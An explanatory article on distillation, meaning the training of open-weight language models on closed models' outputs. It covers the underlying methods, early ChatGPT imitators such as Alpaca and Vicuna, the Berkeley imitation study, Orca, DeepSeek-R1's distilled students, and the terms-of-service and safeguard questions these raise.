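# Open-weight models trained on the outputs of closed models

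## What does it mean to train an open model on a closed one's outputs?

Some developers publish their language models for anyone to download (open models), while others keep theirs on their own servers and sell access (closed models). Since 2023, many developers of open models have trained them partly on text generated by closed models. They send a closed model many questions and train their own model on the answers. If they publish the trained model, anyone can download a copy with whatever abilities it gained from the closed one.

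### Weights, training and access

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights or parameters. A comparatively short program uses the weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two models of the same design differ only in the values of their weights.

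Developers first set a model's weights by pretraining. A training program works through an enormous amount of general text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, since it may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, use "post-training" for everything after the large-scale pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts are scored and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OLMo 2, a model whose makers published all their training data, gives an idea of the proportions, with 22.4 terabytes of pretraining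 text and 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. People who could never pay for pretraining can often pay for fine-tuning, which is usually the stage where developers use text from another model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In a Harvard lecture, Nathan Lambert, who builds such models, gave Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi as examples. His book *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for developers who also release the training data and code, which few do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders therefore usually can't look up whether a closed model's answers were in the training set.

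The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, does not release its weights, the numbers that define the model. Other people use the model through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets programs send requests and receive answers. They get only text back, and every request passes through servers that the developer controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights and can run or alter them on a private machine without the developer finding out. This difference affects safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so a downloaded copy also refuses them unless someone trains that behavior away. Filters, monitoring and account bans require the model to run on a server that the developer controls. For example, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms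 of Service* (2026) provide for logging paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations.

Open-weight models reach the same level of ability as the best closed ones a few months later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put this lag at 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo as of 3 December 2026.

### Distillation, with the teacher's probabilities and without them

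Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). At Google, the most accurate systems, often averages of several networks, were too slow and expensive to serve to large numbers of users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, and trained a small network to reproduce the behaviour of a large one.

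This worked well because the student was trained on the teacher's whole probability distribution. An ordinary label on a photograph records only that the picture shows a BMW. A trained classifier also gives a probability to every other category, and those small numbers contain information. In the paper's example, the chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck is tiny, but still many times greater than the chance of mistaking it for a carrot. A student that matches all these numbers learns how the teacher generalises, as well as its best guesses.

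The small numbers can be so small that they hardly affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened the distribution first. A network computes a raw score `z_i` for each category `i` and turns the scores into probabilities with

`q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

where `T`, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising `T` pulls the probabilities together. Two categories whose probabilities stand at a million to one when `T` is 1 stand at about two to one when `T` is 20. The student then trains at the same high temperature to minimise `−Σ_i q_i log p_i`, the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities `q` and its own probabilities `p`, and goes back to a temperature of 1 for use.

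On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities, softened at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned enough about what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

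A buyer of API access usually gets none of those probabilities, only the text. The method for that situation is older than the chatbots. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, were compressing translation systems, and one of their recipes had three steps: train a teacher, have it translate the training sentences, and train the student on those translations as if they were ordinary data. The student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. Carried over to a chatbot, the quantity to minimise for one exchange is

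`L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)`

Here `x` is the prompt and `y` is the teacher's answer. `y_t` is the answer's token at position `t`, and `y_<t` is all the tokens before it. `θ` is the student's weights, the only thing that training changes. `p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)` is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's answer so far. The logarithm turns a probability near 1 into a loss near 0 and a small probability into a large loss, and `Σ_t` adds up the losses over the whole answer. This is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives it from the 2015 version by assigning a probability of 1 to the token that the teacher produced and 0 to every other, which reduces the cross-entropy with the teacher's distribution to this single term.

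Training on a teacher's answers instead of its probabilities loses information, but how much depends on the number of answers collected. Kim and Rush note that the student's training loss, averaged over many answers drawn from the teacher, equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's full distribution over answers. Someone who could collect unlimited answers to every prompt would therefore be training on the same target as someone who had the probabilities. One answer per prompt gives a much noisier estimate of that target. In Kim and Rush's English-to-German system, the single translation they kept for each sentence accounted on average for 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Text is easier to use when the two models divide it into different tokens, because the student's trainer can tokenize it again, whereas matching probabilities directly is awkward.

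A closed model's outputs can also be used for more than plain imitation. For *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research collected answers to 200,000 prompts from a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and trained open-weight Qwen and Llama students on them. Some students got ordinary fine-tuning. For others, the researchers also trained a second network to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that scored as the teacher's would. With another OpenAI model as judge, the largest student went from 50.0 to 50.6 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 52.1 with the second method, while the teacher scored 51.7. The experiment is decent evidence that the second method works better than the first. It is poor evidence about how much of GPT-5's ability a small model can learn, because the student was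 already within two points of the teacher before it trained on any GPT-5 answers.

### One exchange as a training example

Suppose someone sends a closed model the prompt "Why does ice float?" and gets back "Ice is less dense than water." A script saves the prompt and reply as one record. Before training, it puts them into the student's chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that shows where the user's and assistant's messages begin. It then splits the result into tokens. The question is `x` and the answer is `y`, with "Ice" as `y_1`, "is" as `y_2`, and so on.

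At the fourth position, the student's input is the question followed by "Ice is less", and its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "dense" a probability of 0.25, the loss there is −log 0.25, or about 1.39; at a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. The training program adds up the losses along the answer, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the total, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. Trainers mask the prompt's tokens and compute the loss on the answer alone, as *SODA* (2026) specifies in its version of the formula, so the student is trained only to produce answers.

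The teacher may have given "compact" a small probability at that fourth position and "salty" almost none. A student trained by the 2015 method would have learned from those probabilities, but the saved record contains only the word "dense".

The loss is calculated the same way whether a closed model or a human expert wrote `y`. `y` can also be long, because many recent models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step working, before their final answer. Someone collecting outputs who can obtain the trace puts it at the front of `y`. OpenAI hides its models' traces from users partly to prevent this, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an attempt to extract them.

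### Whose permission it takes

Developers routinely distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, also describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" that leading labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that distillation is used to adapt models to specialised fields such as the life sciences. Companies now call the unwelcome kind "adversarial distillation", which OpenAI defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another model. It uses the same training method, but without permission.

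The large developers' terms withhold permission to train competing models on their outputs. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using its services to train competing AI models without approval, and Google bars the development of models that compete with its own. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses forbids using outputs to develop competing models, except for classifiers and similar tools that the customer doesn't distribute, and for fine-tuning the models that OpenAI offers for that purpose. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply the same ban to ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI and Anthropic assign ownership of outputs to the customer, and Google doesn't claim ownership of them, so a customer can own an output and still have agreed not to train a competing model on it. That agreement binds the people who made it, but how far a developer can enforce it is a separate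 question.

### The chain, and who can break it

Five steps lead from a closed model to freely available copies of its abilities, and different people can stop the process at different steps.

The process starts with queries to the closed model, and its developer has the most control at this stage. The developer can turn customers away, look for suspicious patterns, suspend accounts, or change what the model reveals. These defenses are imperfect. For example, Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing those Anthropic banned. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that newer methods cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. That is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that developers can limit harvesting.

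The answers then go into a dataset. Closing an account doesn't delete answers already saved from it, so whoever holds the file decides what happens to it. If the holder posts it online, the hosting site can take it down, though others may have copied it by then. The file may also contain some of the teacher's own training data. Barbero and colleagues showed that open-weight models sometimes repeat their training examples almost word for word, and they infer that a student can be trained partly on its teacher's original data. They tested only open models, with a technique that doesn't carry over directly to closed ones.

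The student's developer fine-tunes it on computers that the developer owns or rents. Either the developer or anyone who controls its supply of computing power can stop the training. Anthropic argues that limits on advanced chips also limit how much illicit distillation a laboratory can do. This is plausible for a large laboratory's flagship model but much less so for a small student like the Microsoft team's, whose training runs took about 2,400 steps.

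The student's developer then decides whether to publish the weights. It could instead keep them private, or sell access through its own API with whatever safeguards it likes. Once it publishes them, it can delete its upload but not the copies on other people's machines. It can attach a licence that restricts use, though Lambert points out that courts have yet to test many of these conditions.

Anyone with a copy of the open model's weights can make a derivative model by fine-tuning them further, merging them with another model's, or compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. Each new publisher decides what to release, and no one party can stop them all. The closed model's developer could have refused the first query, but may not know which derivatives trace back to its model's answers.

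If every link holds, a company that sells API access to a closed model also supplies the training data for open-weight models with some of the same abilities, and those models can't be recalled once released. Whether the links hold, and how much ability is transferred, are empirical questions. The chain also matters for judging open releases, which people often assess by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to a baseline of existing tools and models. The publisher of a distilled student can argue that its abilities were already available to anyone who paid for API access. A critic can reply that the API came with filters, monitoring and the threat of a ban, and that the download has none of these. How does the chain change the baseline, and does that favour the publisher or the critic?

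## What did the first imitators of ChatGPT gain?

In the spring of 2023, small teams at universities and companies trained open models on text from OpenAI's models, often for a few hundred dollars, and several reported results close to the originals. These projects were the first popular test of how much ability an open model can gain from a closed one. They made open models much easier to use. But researchers at Berkeley tested what models trained this way knew, and found that the models had improved mostly in how they answered.

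### Self-Instruct

A base model needs thousands of example instructions and answers before it reliably does what people ask, and paying people to write them is expensive. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a language model write nearly all of them. They and their labmates started a pool with 175 tasks written by hand. A script then repeatedly drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to add new ones. GPT-3 was also prompted to write inputs and answers for each new task. A filter removed any instruction worded too much like an existing one, and the rest joined the pool for the next round.

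The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and judged the answer acceptable in 58% of them. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on these examples still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The score measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer. An early instruction-following version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

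GPT-3 was both teacher and student in this experiment, so apart from the 175 seed tasks, the data contained only what GPT-3 could already produce. Before the fine-tuning, it mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop at the right point. Afterwards, it attempted the task. Fine-tuning can therefore raise a score greatly while adding almost no knowledge, so a student that improves after training on a stronger teacher's answers hasn't necessarily gained the teacher's knowledge.

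### Alpaca

The next ingredient was a better open base model. In February 2023, Meta gave academic researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, which soon leaked to everyone else, as Wolfe, in *Imitation Models and the Open-Source LLM Revolution*, recounts. On 13 March, a group at Stanford put LLaMA and Self-Instruct together. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe four steps:

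1. They took the same 175 seed tasks.
2. They prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well, to write more tasks and answer them. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500 in API fees.
3. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on those examples. This took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and cost less than $100.
4. Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

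The $600 total leaves out the largest expense, Meta's pretraining of that LLaMA model, which took about 82,000 chip-hours, compared with 24 for the Stanford team's fine-tuning. Still, people noticed how little it had cost to turn a base model into something like OpenAI's product. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Alpaca*, said he thought most people hadn't realised what a big deal this was.

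The 90–89 result is weaker than it looks. With only 179 comparisons, it is consistent with a true preference for Alpaca anywhere from about 43% to 58%. A larger problem is that the test used tasks like writing emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is usually a good one, so it could show little about knowledge or difficult reasoning. Taori and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary and said that Alpaca seemed prone to making things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

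The team also put a public demo online, with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical watermark in the answers. It took the demo down on 21 March, eight days after the announcement. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the team cited "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters" and that the code remained public.

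Taori and colleagues accepted that publishing their recipe would show bad actors what was feasible, but judged that the benefits to research were greater. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data and weights would add minimal further risk, because anyone could repeat such a simple procedure. This is an early example of a marginal-risk argument. It is reasonable within its limits, but it counts only the risk added after the recipe was public, and publishing the recipe was also their decision.

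Others quickly reused the data. On 24 March, the software company Databricks announced Dolly in *Hello Dolly* (2023). Willison explains in *Hello Dolly* that Databricks had trained GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021, on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Because it reused these examples, Databricks didn't need to send OpenAI any queries. The training made GPT-J, too, respond much more like ChatGPT.

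### Vicuna and the "90%" figure

LMSYS, a team from Berkeley, Stanford and several other universities, didn't have to buy any answers for Vicuna either. It downloaded about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team removed some poor or inappropriate conversations, split long ones, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for a day at a cost of around $300. TechTalks reported that by June ShareGPT held more than 275,000 examples.

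This kind of harvesting is very hard for a closed model's developer to detect, because the queries came from ordinary users who wanted answers for their own purposes, and no single account collected a dataset. The conversations were also good training material, since they contained real requests and follow-up questions instead of tasks that a model invented.

LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on scores from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. LMSYS wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help, ten in each of eight categories. It then gave GPT-4 pairs of answers, one from Vicuna and one from another model, to score out of ten. Vicuna got 638 points in total to ChatGPT's 693, or 92% as many.

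That doesn't mean Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could. LMSYS's other results show how compressed the scale was. The untuned LLaMA, which often ignores instructions, scored 74% of Vicuna's total by the same method, and Alpaca scored 83%. The scores also depended on the opponent. Vicuna's answers to the same 80 questions earned 638 points when compared with ChatGPT's and 704 when compared with Alpaca's. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher than Vicuna's on 55% of the questions.

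LMSYS also found that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, and admitted that Vicuna itself was weak at reasoning and mathematics. It marked the 90% claim with an asterisk and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but many readers ignored the caveat. Wolfe writes that the research community, encouraged by a run of similar projects, quickly came to believe open models would dominate. One of these projects, GPT4All, was trained on more than 800,000 ChatGPT answers and could run on an ordinary laptop.

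### How common the practice became

Audits of public fine-tuning data give some idea of the scale. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the origins of popular datasets. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,858 datasets from 44 widely used collections. About 12% contained annotations from OpenAI's models.

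The 12% figure is hard to judge because the datasets are counted unevenly. Five large compilations account for 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets. Alpaca counts as one dataset, while a compilation called Flan counts as 450. The trend over time is more informative. Among datasets from 2023, 61% carried a non-commercial or academic-only restriction, against an average of 20% in earlier years. Mahari and colleagues classed OpenAI's ban on training competitors as a non-commercial restriction. Nearly half of all the restricted datasets were machine-generated, compared with about 13% of the others.

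*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up covering 3,717 text datasets, found that people used OpenAI's models more often than any other developer's to generate data. ChatGPT, with no version given, contributed to 15.0% of the synthetic datasets and GPT-4 to 14.4%. These shares may overlap because one dataset can draw on several models. The datasets held less than a thousandth as much synthetic text as encyclopedia text in 2020, and a tenth as much by 2024.

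The origin of the data was often easy to miss. In the follow-up audit, 73% of the text, measured in tokens, came with a licence that allowed commercial use even though at least one of its sources forbade it. In many cases that source was a model whose developer bans competing uses. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a programming model that its makers licensed for commercial use after training it on OpenAI's output. The audits don't measure how much each dataset contributed to any particular model, and they leave out private data. But they show that by 2024 anyone assembling a fine-tuning set from popular public sources was likely to include OpenAI's text, perhaps without knowing it.

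### Writing the examples by hand

Some developers avoided closed models' outputs. Databricks's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that customers' most common question about Dolly was whether they could use it in their business. They couldn't, because Stanford had made Dolly's training data with OpenAI's API. Databricks therefore asked its 5,000 employees to write questions, answers, summaries and creative prose (Tech Brew, *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). In April 2023 it released Dolly 2.0 along with 15,000 of these examples, under a licence that lets anyone use them.

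The same month, a separate project released *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a large public set of conversations written by people. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open fine-tuning datasets, used 34,795 examples from it.

Developers could therefore teach a base model to follow instructions without using a closed model's outputs, but those outputs saved them the labour of writing examples. Stanford paid about one cent for each of its examples, less than most people would accept for writing a careful answer. If access to OpenAI's models had stopped in early 2023, open chat models would still have arrived, though probably somewhat later and at greater cost.

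### The Berkeley test

In May 2023, two months after Vicuna, a group at Berkeley posted a much more careful study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They trained their own imitators of ChatGPT, varying the base model and the amount of data. The base models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

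The researchers' main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published comparison of ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. All of it was already on the web, so they didn't need the API for this part of the study. They found much less repetition among the prompts than in a standard set of instructions.

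The first results seemed to confirm the excitement. The researchers showed about 70 paid crowd workers pairs of answers to 255 prompts, without saying which came from ChatGPT. The workers rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, a high score for a 13-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and its ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

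The ratings soon stopped improving as the researchers added data, which made them suspicious. They then tested the models on four benchmarks with definite right answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects; Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia; HumanEval, a set of short programming problems; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on ShareGPT-Mix didn't improve the scores on any of these benchmarks, even with more data, and sometimes lowered them.

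Gudibande and colleagues measured style to explain why the human ratings were so different. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, the imitator did so 81% of the time, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both answered a technical question about machine learning with an overview, a numbered list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong, but a rater who didn't know the subject could easily have thought them equally good.

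The raters and the benchmarks disagreed partly because they weren't testing quite the same abilities. The researchers had removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't check them. The drop on Natural Questions may also overstate the harm, since that benchmark gives credit only for an exact match, and a model trained on chatty conversations may wrap a correct answer in extra words. Gudibande and colleagues blame such drops on a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The imitators' failure to improve on MMLU is harder to explain this way, because the researchers scored it by which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so style made little difference.

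### Broad and narrow imitation

ShareGPT-Mix was meant for broad imitation, or copying a model's behaviour across everything people ask of it. Gudibande and colleagues also tried narrow imitation, in which the student copies the teacher on a single task. For factual questions, they gave ChatGPT a few sample questions in the style of Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 more, with answers. For summaries, they had it summarise 200,000 passages from another dataset and tested the students on news articles.

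| Student | Training data | Factual questions (% correct) | News summaries (overlap score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | narrow | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | narrow | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

On factual questions, narrow training closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while broad training widened it. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying a whole model. On summaries, however, broad training helped the smaller LLaMA almost as much as narrow training did (6.6 points versus 7.1), possibly because ShareGPT contains some requests for summaries.

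It's also unclear how much the student models learned about the world from 6,000 trivia questions, since the test questions mostly concern other facts. Some of the gain probably came from learning to give the short, bare answers that the benchmark rewards, which would again mean drawing on knowledge the models already had.

Narrow imitation still matters a great deal for risk, because a person who wants to misuse a model may need only one of its abilities, and a few thousand well-chosen queries are cheap and hard to notice. But trivia and summaries are easy tasks that LLaMA could already do to some extent. The experiment doesn't show whether a similarly small dataset could teach a student model a difficult skill that its base model lacked.

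### The base model mattered more

Changing the base model had a much larger effect than adding imitation data. Benchmark scores and human ratings both rose steadily as the Berkeley team moved from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models. The experiment can't isolate the effect of size, because it used only three base models and GPT-2 is older than LLaMA as well as smaller. Gudibande and colleagues say they used size as a stand-in for general quality, which is good enough for comparing the effect of a better base model with that of more imitation data.

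Their explanation is that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. This is plausible because LLaMA was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the largest imitation set contained. They also warn that training a student model on answers it has no basis for knowing may teach it to guess confidently.

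If this is right, the people who downloaded Vicuna in 2023 got LLaMA's knowledge with ChatGPT's way of responding to requests. What they could do with it depended much more on Meta's decision to release LLaMA than on OpenAI's decision to sell access to its models. ChatGPT's way of responding was still useful, because a base model that doesn't follow requests is frustrating for anyone without technical skill, including someone who wants to do harm. The imitation models also became somewhat more cautious, like ChatGPT, and their output became less toxic as the researchers added data.

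Gudibande and colleagues also concluded that imitators posed little threat to a company whose base model was much stronger than anyone else's. They thought a company was more exposed if it relied on a common base model and its own private fine-tuning data, because a rival with an equally good base model could cheaply copy its model's behaviour.

### Orca's reply

The Berkeley team wrote that broad imitation might work with far more data of much higher quality, though they doubted that it would be worth the effort. In June 2023, researchers at Microsoft responded with a model called Orca and argued that such data could be obtained.

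Orca started from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the same size as the largest model in the Berkeley study, but its training data was very different. The Microsoft team took questions from Flan, a large compilation of language tasks, and collected about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. With each question, they sent an instruction to explain the answer, for instance by working step by step or justifying it. Orca therefore trained on the explanations as well as the answers.

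On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7%, against 23.3% for Vicuna and 48.9% for ChatGPT. On questions from professional and academic exams, it beat Vicuna by a wide margin but was a few points behind ChatGPT. It was well behind GPT-4 on both. Earlier imitators had done poorly on this kind of test, so Orca's results are evidence that a model trained on another model's outputs can learn more than its style.

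The comparison is weaker evidence that the explanations were responsible. Orca trained on about six million answers and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations, so the models differed in the amount of training data as well as its type. Orca's questions also came from academic language tasks, which resemble the benchmarks much more closely than ShareGPT's chats do. The Berkeley team had already found that students improve on tasks that the training data covers well, and Orca can be seen as narrow imitation on a great many tasks at once. On that view, the two studies agree more than they seem to, because the Berkeley conclusion that broad imitation doesn't work holds for cheap, haphazard data, while Orca's developers spent more and chose their questions carefully.

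Others copied the idea, and the first Data Provenance audit, later the same year, already lists a public dataset called OpenOrca with 4.2 million examples. At Alpaca's price of about one cent per example, six million answers would cost around $60,000. Orca's longer answers, some of them from a more expensive model, would have cost several times that. This is too much for most student projects but a small expense for a company that pretrains its own models.

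### Stronger base models

Most imitators in 2023 could fairly be called shallow copies, and people still cite the Berkeley study as evidence that distillation produces them. But the study's result depended on a large gap between the student's base model and the teacher, because LLaMA 13B was far weaker than ChatGPT. Today the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a base model has already learned, the same teacher's answers could produce a much more capable student from a stronger base. Gudibande and colleagues made the same point when they warned about rivals with equally good base models.

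For the same reason, a distilled model's high benchmark score today doesn't show how much of its ability came from the closed model. A strong base model might do nearly as well after training on human-written examples, or on its own filtered answers, as GPT-3 was trained in Self-Instruct. In the Microsoft experiment with GPT-5-Chat, ordinary fine-tuning barely improved the largest student. To measure the closed model's contribution, researchers would have to train the same base model without the closed model's outputs and compare the two.

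The Berkeley experiments also used the simplest method, training the students once on finished answers that other people had posted. Gudibande and colleagues list several things they didn't try, such as choosing queries more cleverly or using the teacher to score the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning. The experiments didn't use long reasoning traces either, since ChatGPT didn't produce them in 2023. A finished answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student far less to learn from than a trace does.

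## What changed when reasoning traces became training data?

Most of the models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 copied its style without doing any better on tests with definite right answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small open-weight models, trained on text from a larger model, that did very well on such tests. The main difference was that the text included long reasoning traces as well as final answers. Researchers and hobbyists soon tried the same thing with much less data. Some got impressive results, while others published models that may be no better than the ones they started from.

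### Why the working helps

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's solution to a problem from the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. Two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The solver must count the pile sizes up to 2024 that let the second player force a win, and the answer is 809.

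Suppose a math problem asks how many starting pile sizes make the first player lose a counter-taking game, and the answer is 809. A student model trained on only the question and answer has just those three digits to learn from. A written solution works through small piles and finds that the player to move loses at 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 counters. It then generalizes to multiples of five and numbers two above them, counts 404 sizes of the first kind and 405 of the second, and adds them. Each line is a small step from the lines before it, so a student can learn to predict it. After training, the student can write out its own steps on a new problem and build on them. Many traces also contain mistakes followed by corrections, often starting with "Wait", which give the student examples of checking its work.

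Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a reasoning model's outputs are very hard to train on without its reasoning traces.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

DeepSeek first had to produce good traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes how the company trained its own 671-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training program rewarded those that reached the right answer in the required format, without scoring the reasoning itself. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer and included more checking. Further training made the traces easier to read and the model more useful for ordinary requests. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8%, about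 the same as OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1 at 79.2%.

DeepSeek then generated about 800,000 training samples with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It used no reinforcement learning on these models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of problems from programming contests.

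| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | R1's samples | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | R1's samples | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | R1's samples | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | R1's samples | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | R1's samples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | R1's samples | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B | reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
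| DeepSeek-R1 | (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | (closed) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | (closed) | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

Comparing the students with the two closed models makes them look stronger than they are, because neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a reasoning model. A better baseline is Alibaba's own instruction-tuned 32B Qwen model, which scored 26.7% on the AIME and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond according to Muennighoff and colleagues. DeepSeek's 32B student closed about 46 of the 53 points between that model and R1 on the AIME, but only 13 of about 22 on GPQA Diamond. Science questions depend more on knowing facts, so one would expect this result if traces teach a way of working better than they teach facts. Similarly, the smallest student beat both closed models on the AIME but scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%.

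DeepSeek also ran a comparison that the 2023 imitation studies lacked, training the 32B Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no text from R1. This version scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the distilled one scored 72.6% and also scored higher on every other test. DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model works better for small models than reinforcement learning alone, and takes far less computing power.

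That is good evidence that R1's traces added something the Qwen model wouldn't easily have found on its own. But it covers only one reinforcement learning recipe, and another might have done better. The distilled student also benefited from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already paid for on a much larger model. Someone who collects a closed model's traces through an API gets the same advantage, and that model's developer bears most of the cost.

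### A free teacher

Unlike the large closed developers, DeepSeek lets anyone train other models on R1's outputs. According to Modular, an AI software company, R1's MIT licence permits commercial use, modification and distillation. DeepSeek's six distilled models are also subject to the licences of the Qwen and Llama models they are based on.

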